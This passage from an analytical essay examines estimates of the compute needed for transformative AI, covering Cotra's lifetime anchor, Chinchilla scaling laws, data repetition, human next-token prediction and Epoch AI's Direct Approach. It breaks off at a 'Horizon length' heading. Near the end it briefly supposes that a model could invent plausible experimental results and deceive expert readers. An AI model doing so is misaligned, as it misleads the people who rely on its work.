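The functional method starts from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate and scales up the computation those systems use. Carlsmith considers the retina and the visual cortex, but gives this method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

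Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on about 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP a second. The last method infers computing capacity from how much information the brain moves between its parts. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

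He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the people he interviewed may have been unusually inclined towards low estimates. His figures are amounts of compute he thinks would be sufficient, not measurements of the brain, and a clever program might need much less.

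Carlsmith's main range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 10^9 seconds, and his central figure gives 10^24. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 10^24 FLOP in 29 days at its full speed of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

### How 10^24 became 10^28

Cotra starts her lifetime anchor from the same product and reaches a much larger number in three steps:

1. Multiply 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP.
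2. Multiply by about 1,000 because engineers' methods are probably less efficient than the brain's, which gives 10^27.
3. Reduce the probability of amounts that developers could already afford, which moves the median to about 10^28.

She gives four reasons for the second step. The first is that artificial systems were already using far more than a lifetime of experience without being transformative. Besides GPT-3, she cites OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, at 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, at 10,000. The AlphaStar figure looks too high. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calculates from the program's published training speed that it played for about 13,300 years, or roughly 420 lifetimes of 32 years, which is still a lot of practice for one game.

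Her next reason is that an inefficient model design increases training compute in two ways. A model that needs ten times as much computation per second as the brain will probably also have about ten times as many parameters, and a larger model needs more training data. With ten times the data and ten times the computation per second, training takes 100 times as much compute.

Cotra also draws on a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. He found that the human technologies are typically 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing cost. The second range is more relevant to training, which is more like making something than running it. Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn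 or be given by its designers.

These reasons support a large upward adjustment, but none of them shows that the factor should be 1,000. Cotra says she chose that number "somewhat arbitrarily", and her probability distribution around it has a standard deviation of five powers of ten. The first two reasons also weaken the lifetime anchor itself, because they rest on evidence that machines learn less efficiently than people, while the anchor assumes that machines can learn about as efficiently.

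The third step starts from AlphaStar, which used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, Cotra reasons, some company would have built it, or at least something with a massive economic effect. She therefore gives almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removes about 30% of the original distribution, which is partly why she gives the anchor only a small weight in her forecast.

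The 10^28 figure thus depends partly on what companies had failed to do by 2020. Anyone who repeated the third step today would rule out larger training runs and get a higher median, even if we had learned nothing new about the brain.

Summaries of Cotra's report tend to leave out the second step. Epoch AI presents 10^27 as the direct result of putting in numbers for the brain's speed. *Forecasting*, a textbook appendix based on that summary, also gives 10^27, although its own example of 86 billion neurons at 1,000 operations a second comes to about 10^23 over 32 years. Both make a factor that Cotra chose by judgement look like a finding about biology.

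### The largest training runs

Developers had nearly reached the raw figure by the time Cotra finished her report. The table compares it with six training runs.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
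| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

The figure for GPT-3 comes from *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), and the one for Google's PaLM from Epoch AI. The figures for Llama and DeepSeek are based on six FLOP per active parameter per token and about 15 trillion training tokens each. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4 in 2025, and it is less certain because xAI has not published the details. Some runs in 2026 are probably larger, but the leading developers rarely disclose their training compute.

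PaLM's training compute passed the raw lifetime figure in 2022. Grok 4's passed even the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime. Training runs are close to the adjusted figures but have not reached them, since Grok 4 used half of 10^27 FLOP and a twentieth of 10^28. Cotra's figures also assume the methods of 2020, and each FLOP now achieves more than it did then.

None of these models has made the economy grow at anything like 32% a year. That suggests a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough by itself, but it is weak evidence about a brain-sized network, because none of these models is brain-sized. Cotra points out that the lifetime anchor doesn't assume a model size, so very different training runs can match it.

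PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. The same amount of computation could train a network with 2 × 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, on about 2 billion tokens. That is twice the working figure for a lifetime, so by 2022 a large company could have paid for the computation in Shorty's experiment. Storing the network would have been harder, since its parameters would fill 400 terabytes at 16 bits each.

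The brain-sized network would have 370 times as many parameters as PaLM and be trained on 1/370 as much data, using the same amount of compute. A forecaster cannot tell from total compute which would perform better, because that depends on how much loss falls with more parameters and how much it falls with more data.

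## What the scaling laws say a model of that size needs

The two scaling laws most relevant to this estimate, published in 2020 and 2022, differ widely on how much data a large model needs.

### Two laws, two answers

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that data can grow more slowly than parameters. A model that is too large for its data overfits, meaning it learns quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. They estimated that a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to avoid this, so a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much data. For a fixed compute budget, they recommended using even less data by training a very large model and stopping long before its loss levels off. With ten times as much compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

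*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reached a different conclusion, based on more than 400 training runs at the AI company DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so within a budget, larger models trained on fewer tokens. Loss was clearly lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had too little data. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of the budget. With 100 times the compute, the best model would therefore have about ten times as many parameters and train on about ten times as many tokens. The best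 ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team handled short training runs. Training normally starts with large adjustments to the parameters and ends with small ones. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and used losses from partway through a long run to estimate the results of shorter runs. The adjustments were still large at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been at the end of a short run with its own full schedule. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

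To test their rule, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence for the newer rule, although the team acknowledges that it is a single comparison at large scale.

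### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula that predicts the loss of any combination of size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Because the terms are added, shrinking one that is already close to zero barely reduces the loss, even if the other is still large.

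| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) did the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt. They reconstructed the data from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, then fitted the same formula to 240 runs. The original constants described those runs poorly, for two reasons. First, β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. Second, the software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as one of the original team later confirmed. It had also produced error ranges so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated such ranges would require some 600,000 training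 runs.

At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the ratio the team used. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the team's other methods. The refit is better for deciding how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens, though its constants are also uncertain (B, for example, has a standard error of 1,293).

### A lifetime of data in a brain-sized network

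A network at the low end of the range for the brain has 10^14 parameters, and the working figure for a lifetime of data is 10^9 tokens. If the network trains on those tokens once, the loss can be calculated from the printed constants. N^0.34 is about 57,500, so the size term is 406.4/57,500, or 0.007. D^0.28 is about 331, so the data term is 410.7/331, or 1.24. Adding both terms to E gives a loss of 2.94.

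The table compares this with other runs. The two terms come from the printed constants.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss, printed constants | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, one lifetime | 10^14 | 10^9 | 6 × 10^23 | 0.007 | 1.240 | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Brain-sized, ten lifetimes | 10^14 | 10^10 | 6 × 10^24 | 0.007 | 0.651 | 2.35 | 2.28 |
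| GPT-3 | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla | 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

GPT-3 uses about half as much compute as the brain-sized network and reaches a much lower loss. It typically gives the true next token a probability of 13.5%, compared with about 5% for the brain-sized network. The brain-sized network's size term is smaller by only 0.05, while its data term is larger by almost exactly one. With ten lifetimes of data, the brain-sized network uses 19 times as much compute as GPT-3 and its loss is still higher, though the gap is about a third as large.

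Doubling the parameters to 2 × 10^14, the working figure for the brain's synapses, lowers the loss by less than 0.002. Even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 2.93 after training on 10^9 tokens. The brain-sized network needs 120 to 150 billion tokens to match GPT-3, depending on the constants, so having 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3 only roughly halves the data requirement.

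A much smaller model could reach the same loss with far less compute. With the printed constants, a model with about 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens also has a loss of 2.94. Training it would take about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a forty-thousandth of the compute for the brain-sized network.

The result does not depend on Hoffmann's formula. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a different kind of formula to different text, and it gives a loss of 2.74 for the brain-sized network and 1.66 for GPT-3. These losses are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the gap between the two models is wider than it is there, even though a model needs less data under this formula.

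### The compute-optimal run

For any compute budget, loss is lowest when adding 1% more parameters would reduce it as much as adding 1% more tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10^14 parameters needs 2 × 10^15 tokens and 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. A network with 10^15 parameters needs 2 × 10^16 tokens and 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 100 times the compute because parameters and tokens both grow tenfold.

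The smaller of these runs would use two million times as much data as the working figure for a lifetime, and 50 times as many tokens as the largest training set among recent open models. It would take about 2,400 times the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The larger run would take about as much compute as Cotra's lowest neural-network anchor.

These figures assume that the ratio of 20 holds at sizes no one has tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio from the formula and finds that it stays nearly constant as compute grows only because α and β are nearly equal. The effect of a small difference between them grows over a long extrapolation, as the table shows.

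| Basis | Tokens for 10^14 parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens for 10^15 parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-efficient training | 1.3 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^31 |
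| Printed constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | 5 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^31 | 8.5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^33 |

The refit stays within a factor of two of the simple rule, so the rule is a reasonable central estimate. The printed constants give a much higher data requirement because their β is lower than their α, but that difference is largely a result of the faulty fit. Under the 2020 law, the smaller run would have needed only slightly more compute than Grok 4. Replacing that law raised the compute requirement by a factor of about 1,500.

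The formula is less useful for predicting how good the resulting model would be. With 10^14 parameters and 2 × 10^15 tokens, the printed constants give a loss of 1.72 and the refit gives 1.83. Nearly all the difference comes from E, the floor on the loss. In the refit, the loss is only 0.012 above E, but the standard error on E is 0.03, so we can't tell from these fits how much room for improvement would remain.

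### How far the laws can stretch

All these calculations take a law fitted to text, on models with at most 16 billion parameters, and apply it to a network over 6,000 times larger that learns from a human life. Some evidence suggests that scaling laws hold when extrapolated. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that GPT-3 stayed on the curve fitted in 2020, although it was more than 100 times larger than the largest model used to fit it.

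Other tests are less encouraging. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to the smaller of the original runs and used it to predict the larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026), which compares several formulas, reports that the error of Hoffmann's formula was three to seven times as large for distant extrapolations as for points within the fitted range. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that, at high compute, the best model size grew more slowly than their straight-line fit predicted. If that continues, a brain-sized network would be optimal only at an even larger compute budget.

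Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail well before models reached the size of the brain. The law has no counterpart to E, so its predicted loss keeps falling towards zero. They also noticed that the training runs they recommended would eventually use too little data to reach the losses the law predicted. This contradiction appears at 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that the law must break down at or before that point, when models are still about 100 times smaller than a network with 10^14 parameters.

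The lifetime run is in an even less tested region, with only one token for every 100,000 parameters. When Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the original data, the five runs with the least data for their size had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The researchers could not explain this and left all five out of their main fit. A loss of 2.94 may therefore be too optimistic for a single pass through the data.

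The ratio of training tokens to parameters is less certain for a model that learns from experience instead of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and parameters and tokens still grew in nearly equal proportion. But the ratio between them also depends on the training objective. Most language models learn to predict text from left to right, whereas a diffusion language model learns to restore corrupted text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for the two kinds but recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for diffusion models as Chinchilla's rule does. If a new objective can change the data requirement that much on ordinary text, learning from sight, touch and action could change it much more.

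The result also depends on what counts as data. If we count raw vision instead of words, a person takes in 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 tokens in a lifetime, or 5 to 50 for each of 10^14 parameters. By this count, the brain is close to Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, and there is no data shortage to explain. The match is probably a coincidence, since raw vision is so repetitive, but it shows that we can conclude little from the law until someone justifies a way to convert experience into tokens.

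### Does a network of 10^15 parameters need 10^15 data points?

Shah and Kokotajlo argued about this in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, before Hoffmann's team published. Shah trusted the scaling laws because they seemed precise and fairly robust. He expected machines to remain less data-efficient than people, partly because evolution can build in prior knowledge. Kokotajlo doubted that a network with 10^15 parameters would need roughly 10^15 data points to become useful, or that the average data point would need a long horizon length.

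The figure of 10^15 that Kokotajlo questioned was about right under the scaling law available at the time. The 2020 overfitting rule gives 6 × 10^14 tokens for a network that size. Chinchilla's later ratio raises the compute-optimal amount to 2 × 10^16 tokens, 20 times the figure Kokotajlo questioned.

Kokotajlo's main objection was that a compute-optimal run is the best use of a budget, not the minimum needed for a given level of ability. He suggested that 10^13 parameters and 10^13 data points might be enough. He acknowledged that an extrapolation of how well successive GPT models predicted text suggested they would not match people at it until about 10^15 of each. But other tasks seemed to improve sooner, and he thought strong results across many of them might be a sign of general intelligence. Shah replied that those tasks were comparatively easy, and that systems could be extremely useful,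 and superhuman at every task on Kokotajlo's charts, without being transformative.

Kokotajlo is right about what "compute-optimal" means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than that, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. In Kokotajlo's example, going from 10^13 parameters and 10^13 tokens to 10^15 of each takes 10,000 times as much compute but, by Hoffmann's formula, lowers the predicted loss by only 0.08, or 0.04 with the refit. A forecaster cannot tell from a scaling law whether that improvement matters.

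Still, his objection does little to strengthen the case for a brain-sized network. If a higher loss is good enough, the way to reach it with the least compute is to train a smaller model on an amount of data balanced to its size. Transformative AI would then be closer because it wouldn't require a brain-sized model, but training a huge network on only a lifetime of text would still be an inefficient use of compute.

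Shah suggested that evolution had presumably also optimized for the best performance from its compute, so the compute-optimal run was the right comparison. He accepted that this was uncertain but saw no reason for the uncertainty to favour shorter timelines. Kokotajlo answered that evolution faced a different trade-off, because a longer childhood gives an animal more chances to die before it reproduces and slows population growth. Evolution might therefore have added synapses when more learning time would have used less compute. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, a brain with a thousandth of the synapses and ten times the training would be better.

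Shah thought that the method already allowed for this. Evolution did not design birds solely for power relative to weight, but people still compare birds with aircraft on that measure. Cotra's report had used such comparisons to estimate that evolution's designs were about ten times better than human ones. Shah argued that anyone who expected something different for brains would need to name a specific goal for which evolution sacrificed efficient computing. Kokotajlo replied that his comparison with flight never assumed evolution was optimising for one measure, whereas Shah's use of the scaling laws did.

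Kokotajlo's argument is stronger than Shah's, since a short childhood is a plausible example of the kind of goal Shah asked for. The size of the mismatch also supports him. Counting only words, the brain gets two million times less data than Chinchilla's ratio recommends for 10^14 parameters, so a tenfold allowance for evolution's skill makes little difference. But his argument gives forecasters no reason to think that an artificial network could learn well at the brain's ratio of data to parameters. The brain may just learn by a different method, for which nobody has measured a scaling law.

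They also disagreed about how quickly training would become more efficient. Kokotajlo had heard from AI researchers that existing techniques could cut the data requirement by several powers of ten. Shah asked why nobody had used them, since a thousandfold reduction would cut the cost of training a model like GPT-3 to around $1,000. He offered to bet ten to one against anyone managing that within a year. But when Kokotajlo asked about a hundredfold reduction in compute by 2030, Shah declined to bet against it.

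### Training when data is scarce

The formula assumes that a model sees each token once, but a developer with little data and plenty of compute can train on the same data repeatedly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. At the largest size, 8.7 billion parameters, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

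Further repetition helps less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this with a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have the same value:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. With few repeats, D′ is almost equal to the total number of tokens processed, but it can never exceed 16 times U, no matter how many repeats there are. A lifetime's 10^9 tokens are therefore worth at most 1.6 × 10^10 fresh tokens. If all 10^14 parameters kept their full value, that many fresh tokens would lower the brain-sized network's loss from 2.94 to about 2.27.

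They probably would not, because surplus parameters lose their value even faster than repeated data. For 100 million tokens, the best model for a single pass had about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from a model 20 to 60 times larger, trained for 20 to 60 passes, which took around 7,000 times as much compute and cut the loss by more than half. Beyond that, loss began to rise. Scaling the 7 million in proportion suggests that a brain-sized network trained on 10^9 tokens would perform like one with about a billion parameters at most. Its loss would be roughly 2.6.

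More recent work has found ways to make surplus parameters useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. Standard methods reached a loss of 3.75 at best, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the data.

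They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages a model from memorising its data. The best value for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss closely followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters. The loss in this formula approaches a limit of 3.43 as the model grows, and at 1.4 billion parameters it is already within 0.04 of that limit. Enlarging the model to the size of the brain would barely lower the loss, because the limit depends on the data.

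Combining several models worked better than enlarging one. Kim and colleagues trained models separately from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the loss would fall to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. The factor of 5.17 comes from extrapolating one fitted curve from another, but a group of five models that they actually trained, with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a factor of 3.75. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens showed similar gains, so the benefit does not seem limited to tiny datasets. The finished system does not have to be large, since a single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by a group of eight, kept 83% of the group's improvement.

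Their largest reported gain is a factor of 17.5, on mathematical text. Eight copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. This is weaker evidence about learning from scratch, because Llama had already trained on a large general collection of text. Some of the gain came from updating the parameters after smaller batches of text than the longer run used.

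Changing the training objective can also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion language models overtake left-to-right models when data is scarce but compute is plentiful. A diffusion model can train on many corrupted versions of the same passage, so it learns more from repeated text. But diffusion models need extra data when a developer is trying to save compute, so the data requirement depends partly on which resource is scarce.

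These experiments give a rough best case for Shorty's network. Unlimited repetition makes data worth at most 16 times as much, and the methods Kim's team used add a factor of about five over a baseline that already repeats its data. Together they would make a lifetime's 10^9 tokens worth about 8 × 10^10. This is generous, because models overfit before they get the full benefit of repetition, and it assumes that every parameter remains fully useful. With 10^14 parameters, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of about 2.06, slightly worse than GPT-3's.

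## Estimating what a given loss lets a model do

Loss is an average over every token in a body of text, and most tokens reveal little about whether a model can do useful work. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument. A model that raises its probability for the right token from 10% to 90% on those tokens lowers its average loss by only 0.002. A forecaster therefore needs some other way to estimate what a model can do from its predicted loss.

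### Extrapolating benchmark scores

The best-known early attempt is Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden started from the scores that the eight models in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper got on 11 categories of test, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He rescaled the scores so that 0% meant random guessing and 100% meant his estimate of the best possible result, then plotted them against the logarithm of each model's loss. Scores in most categories improved at a similar and fairly steady rate. He extended the trends with straight lines and S-curves, and used the 2020 scaling law to work out how many parameters and how much data and compute each loss would take.

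Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would need at least 1,000 times more compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020, and that 100,000 to a million times more would more likely than not be enough. At that point, the model would have about as many parameters as Cotra's median for a transformative model, which he took as some support for her figure. But he did not expect near-perfect scores to be enough to make a model transformative. He thought such a model could easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably could not automate most human economic activity.

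Kokotajlo told Shah that human-level text prediction would take about 10^15 parameters and 10^15 data points, a figure he got from data Finnveden had given him. Finnveden's published essay is about benchmarks and does not estimate when models will predict text as well as people.

Finnveden's method depends on the assumption that two models with the same loss are equally capable, whether they reached it through size or data. He considered this reasonable for GPT-like models of various sizes. The assumption is much riskier for a brain-sized network trained on a lifetime of words. GPT-3, the largest model in his fit, had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, while the brain-sized network would have one token for every 100,000 parameters. A smaller model could match the brain-sized network's loss, but we do not know whether the two would have the same abilities.

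The shape of the curves is also uncertain. Scores for arithmetic and for unscrambling letters barely improved with size among the smaller models, then rose quickly among larger ones. When the data are noisy, a forecaster cannot tell where an S-curve bends until well past that point. The tests can also mislead, because models sometimes find statistical shortcuts and test designers often remove the questions that existing models can answer.

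Even so, benchmark scores have been fairly predictable. When Finnveden added GPT-4 in 2023, its average on the four tests with comparable scores was on the trend. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports errors below 10% for more than half of the tasks it examined, though some errors were much larger. Forecasts may not even need to use loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in training compute. This law assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so it can't be used for a brain-sized network with a lifetime of data. Even with better forecasts of test scores, we would still need to determine which score would mean that AI is transformative.

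### Human-level loss

An obvious threshold is the loss a person would have at the same task. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means that the predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. One estimate, from a 2020 presentation on GPT-3, put perplexity at 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, so by that estimate GPT-3 was still worse than people at predicting words.

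*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the figure of 12 to an experiment in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The experimenters fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak language models and extended it far beyond them, so the figure did not come from people predicting text. Other studies tested human prediction directly. In one, a group of 50 people correctly guessed 28% of the next words in a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

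Shlegeris and colleagues asked 60 people to read passages of ordinary web text and guess each next token, and showed them the right answer after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same material, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their scores stayed between 26% and 32%.

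Part of the gap exists because people aren't used to the way language models divide text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a guess is, so they ran a second experiment to estimate human perplexity. Because nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, 54 participants saw two candidates, usually the true next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and stated how likely each was to be the true one. The estimated human perplexity was worse than that model's. This evidence is weaker, because participants could choose only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring confusing. A person who understands the text but states probabilities badly would look like a poor predictor.

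Models have since moved further ahead. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that models predict so well largely because of memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", while many readers have never learned the name or have forgotten it. A model can also recall the exact words of a passage thousands of words earlier. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better were also better at predicting which words slow human readers down. Among newer models the relationship has reversed, because they assign high probabilities to words that people don't expect.

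These results rule out human-level loss as a threshold for TAI. A model with about a millionth as many parameters as the brain has synapses has already passed it, and nobody would call that model transformative. The results also mean that Kokotajlo's figure of 10^15 must have relied on an estimate of human loss that was far too low.

Human-level loss fails as a threshold because predicting text and writing it are different skills. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, but a predictor has to give a suitable probability to every continuation a writer might choose. A model that imitated human writing perfectly would have a loss of E, the floor in Hoffmann's formula. "Human-level loss" could therefore mean either the loss people get when they predict text, which tiny models beat, or E, which no finite model reaches.

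### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) look for a useful threshold between those two values. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much of a model's output an expert would have to read to reliably tell it from a human expert's work. If the expert would need more text than the whole work contains, they argue, the model must be about as competent as the people it imitates. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

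The calculation uses the gap between a model's loss and the floor E. In theory, this gap is the average amount of evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about whether the author is a person or the model. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start the judge at even odds. To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is 2.2. Allowing for the 10% of cases in which the judge settles on the wrong answer, the average evidence needed is about 1.76.
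2. Divide 1.76 by the gap. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor on the printed constants, so an ideal judge would need about seven tokens.
3. Multiply by a "slowdown factor", because people notice only a fraction of the evidence in a text. At a factor of 53, an expert would need about 380 tokens to identify Chinchilla.

The table applies this to four of the training runs discussed earlier, using the printed constants. The three slowdown factors are the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile in Epoch AI's version of the model.

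| Run | Loss above the floor | Tokens needed, slowdown 10 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, one lifetime of words | 1.25 | 14 | 75 | 410 |
| GPT-3 | 0.31 | 55 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Chinchilla | 0.25 | 70 | 380 | 2,100 |
| Brain-sized, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.028 | 610 | 3,300 | 18,000 |

Epoch AI suggests scientific research as the transformative task and puts a typical paper at 5,600 tokens. With the median slowdown, a model's loss would have to be within 0.017 of the floor for its papers to pass. By Hoffmann's formula, reaching that loss with the least compute means training about 8 × 10^13 parameters on 4 × 10^16 tokens, which takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The parameter count is close to the brain's only by coincidence, since the calculation doesn't involve the brain. The refitted constants lower the compute to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

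Barnett and Besiroglu describe their result as a soft upper bound. A machine can be competent without imitating people, as Go programs are, so there may be ways to automate research with less compute. Epoch AI therefore lowered its estimates of the compute required. It also adjusted them because training runs of 10^25 FLOP had not produced TAI by 2023. After adding projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, it got a median date of 2029 for TAI, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. It warned that these dates were not its authors' overall view.

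Much of that range comes from guesswork. Epoch AI polled its own staff for the slowdown factor and for the length of text that would be enough. The 80% interval for that length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring it by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed with that of an ideal judge.

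Such an experiment would not remove the dependence on E. The standard error on E in the refit is 0.03, nearly twice the margin of 0.017 that a model would have to reach. In addition, the formula describes general web text, and Epoch AI acknowledges that scientific writing may behave differently. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have mostly studied scaling laws on one fixed mix of data and know little about what happens when the mix changes.

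A further problem is the assumption that a model must be competent if experts cannot tell its work from a person's. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example that an AI can program if nobody can tell whether it or an expert wrote a body of code. This is convincing for code because a judge can run it, but less convincing for a scientific paper, which reports experiments done elsewhere. A model could invent plausible results and deceive an expert reader without being able to do the research. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and tools, which would help, but repeating every experiment is a very different test from only reading the paper.

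### Horizon length

Cotra's neural-network anchors do not use a target loss. They start from the size of the model and the kind of task, and estimate how much experience training would take:

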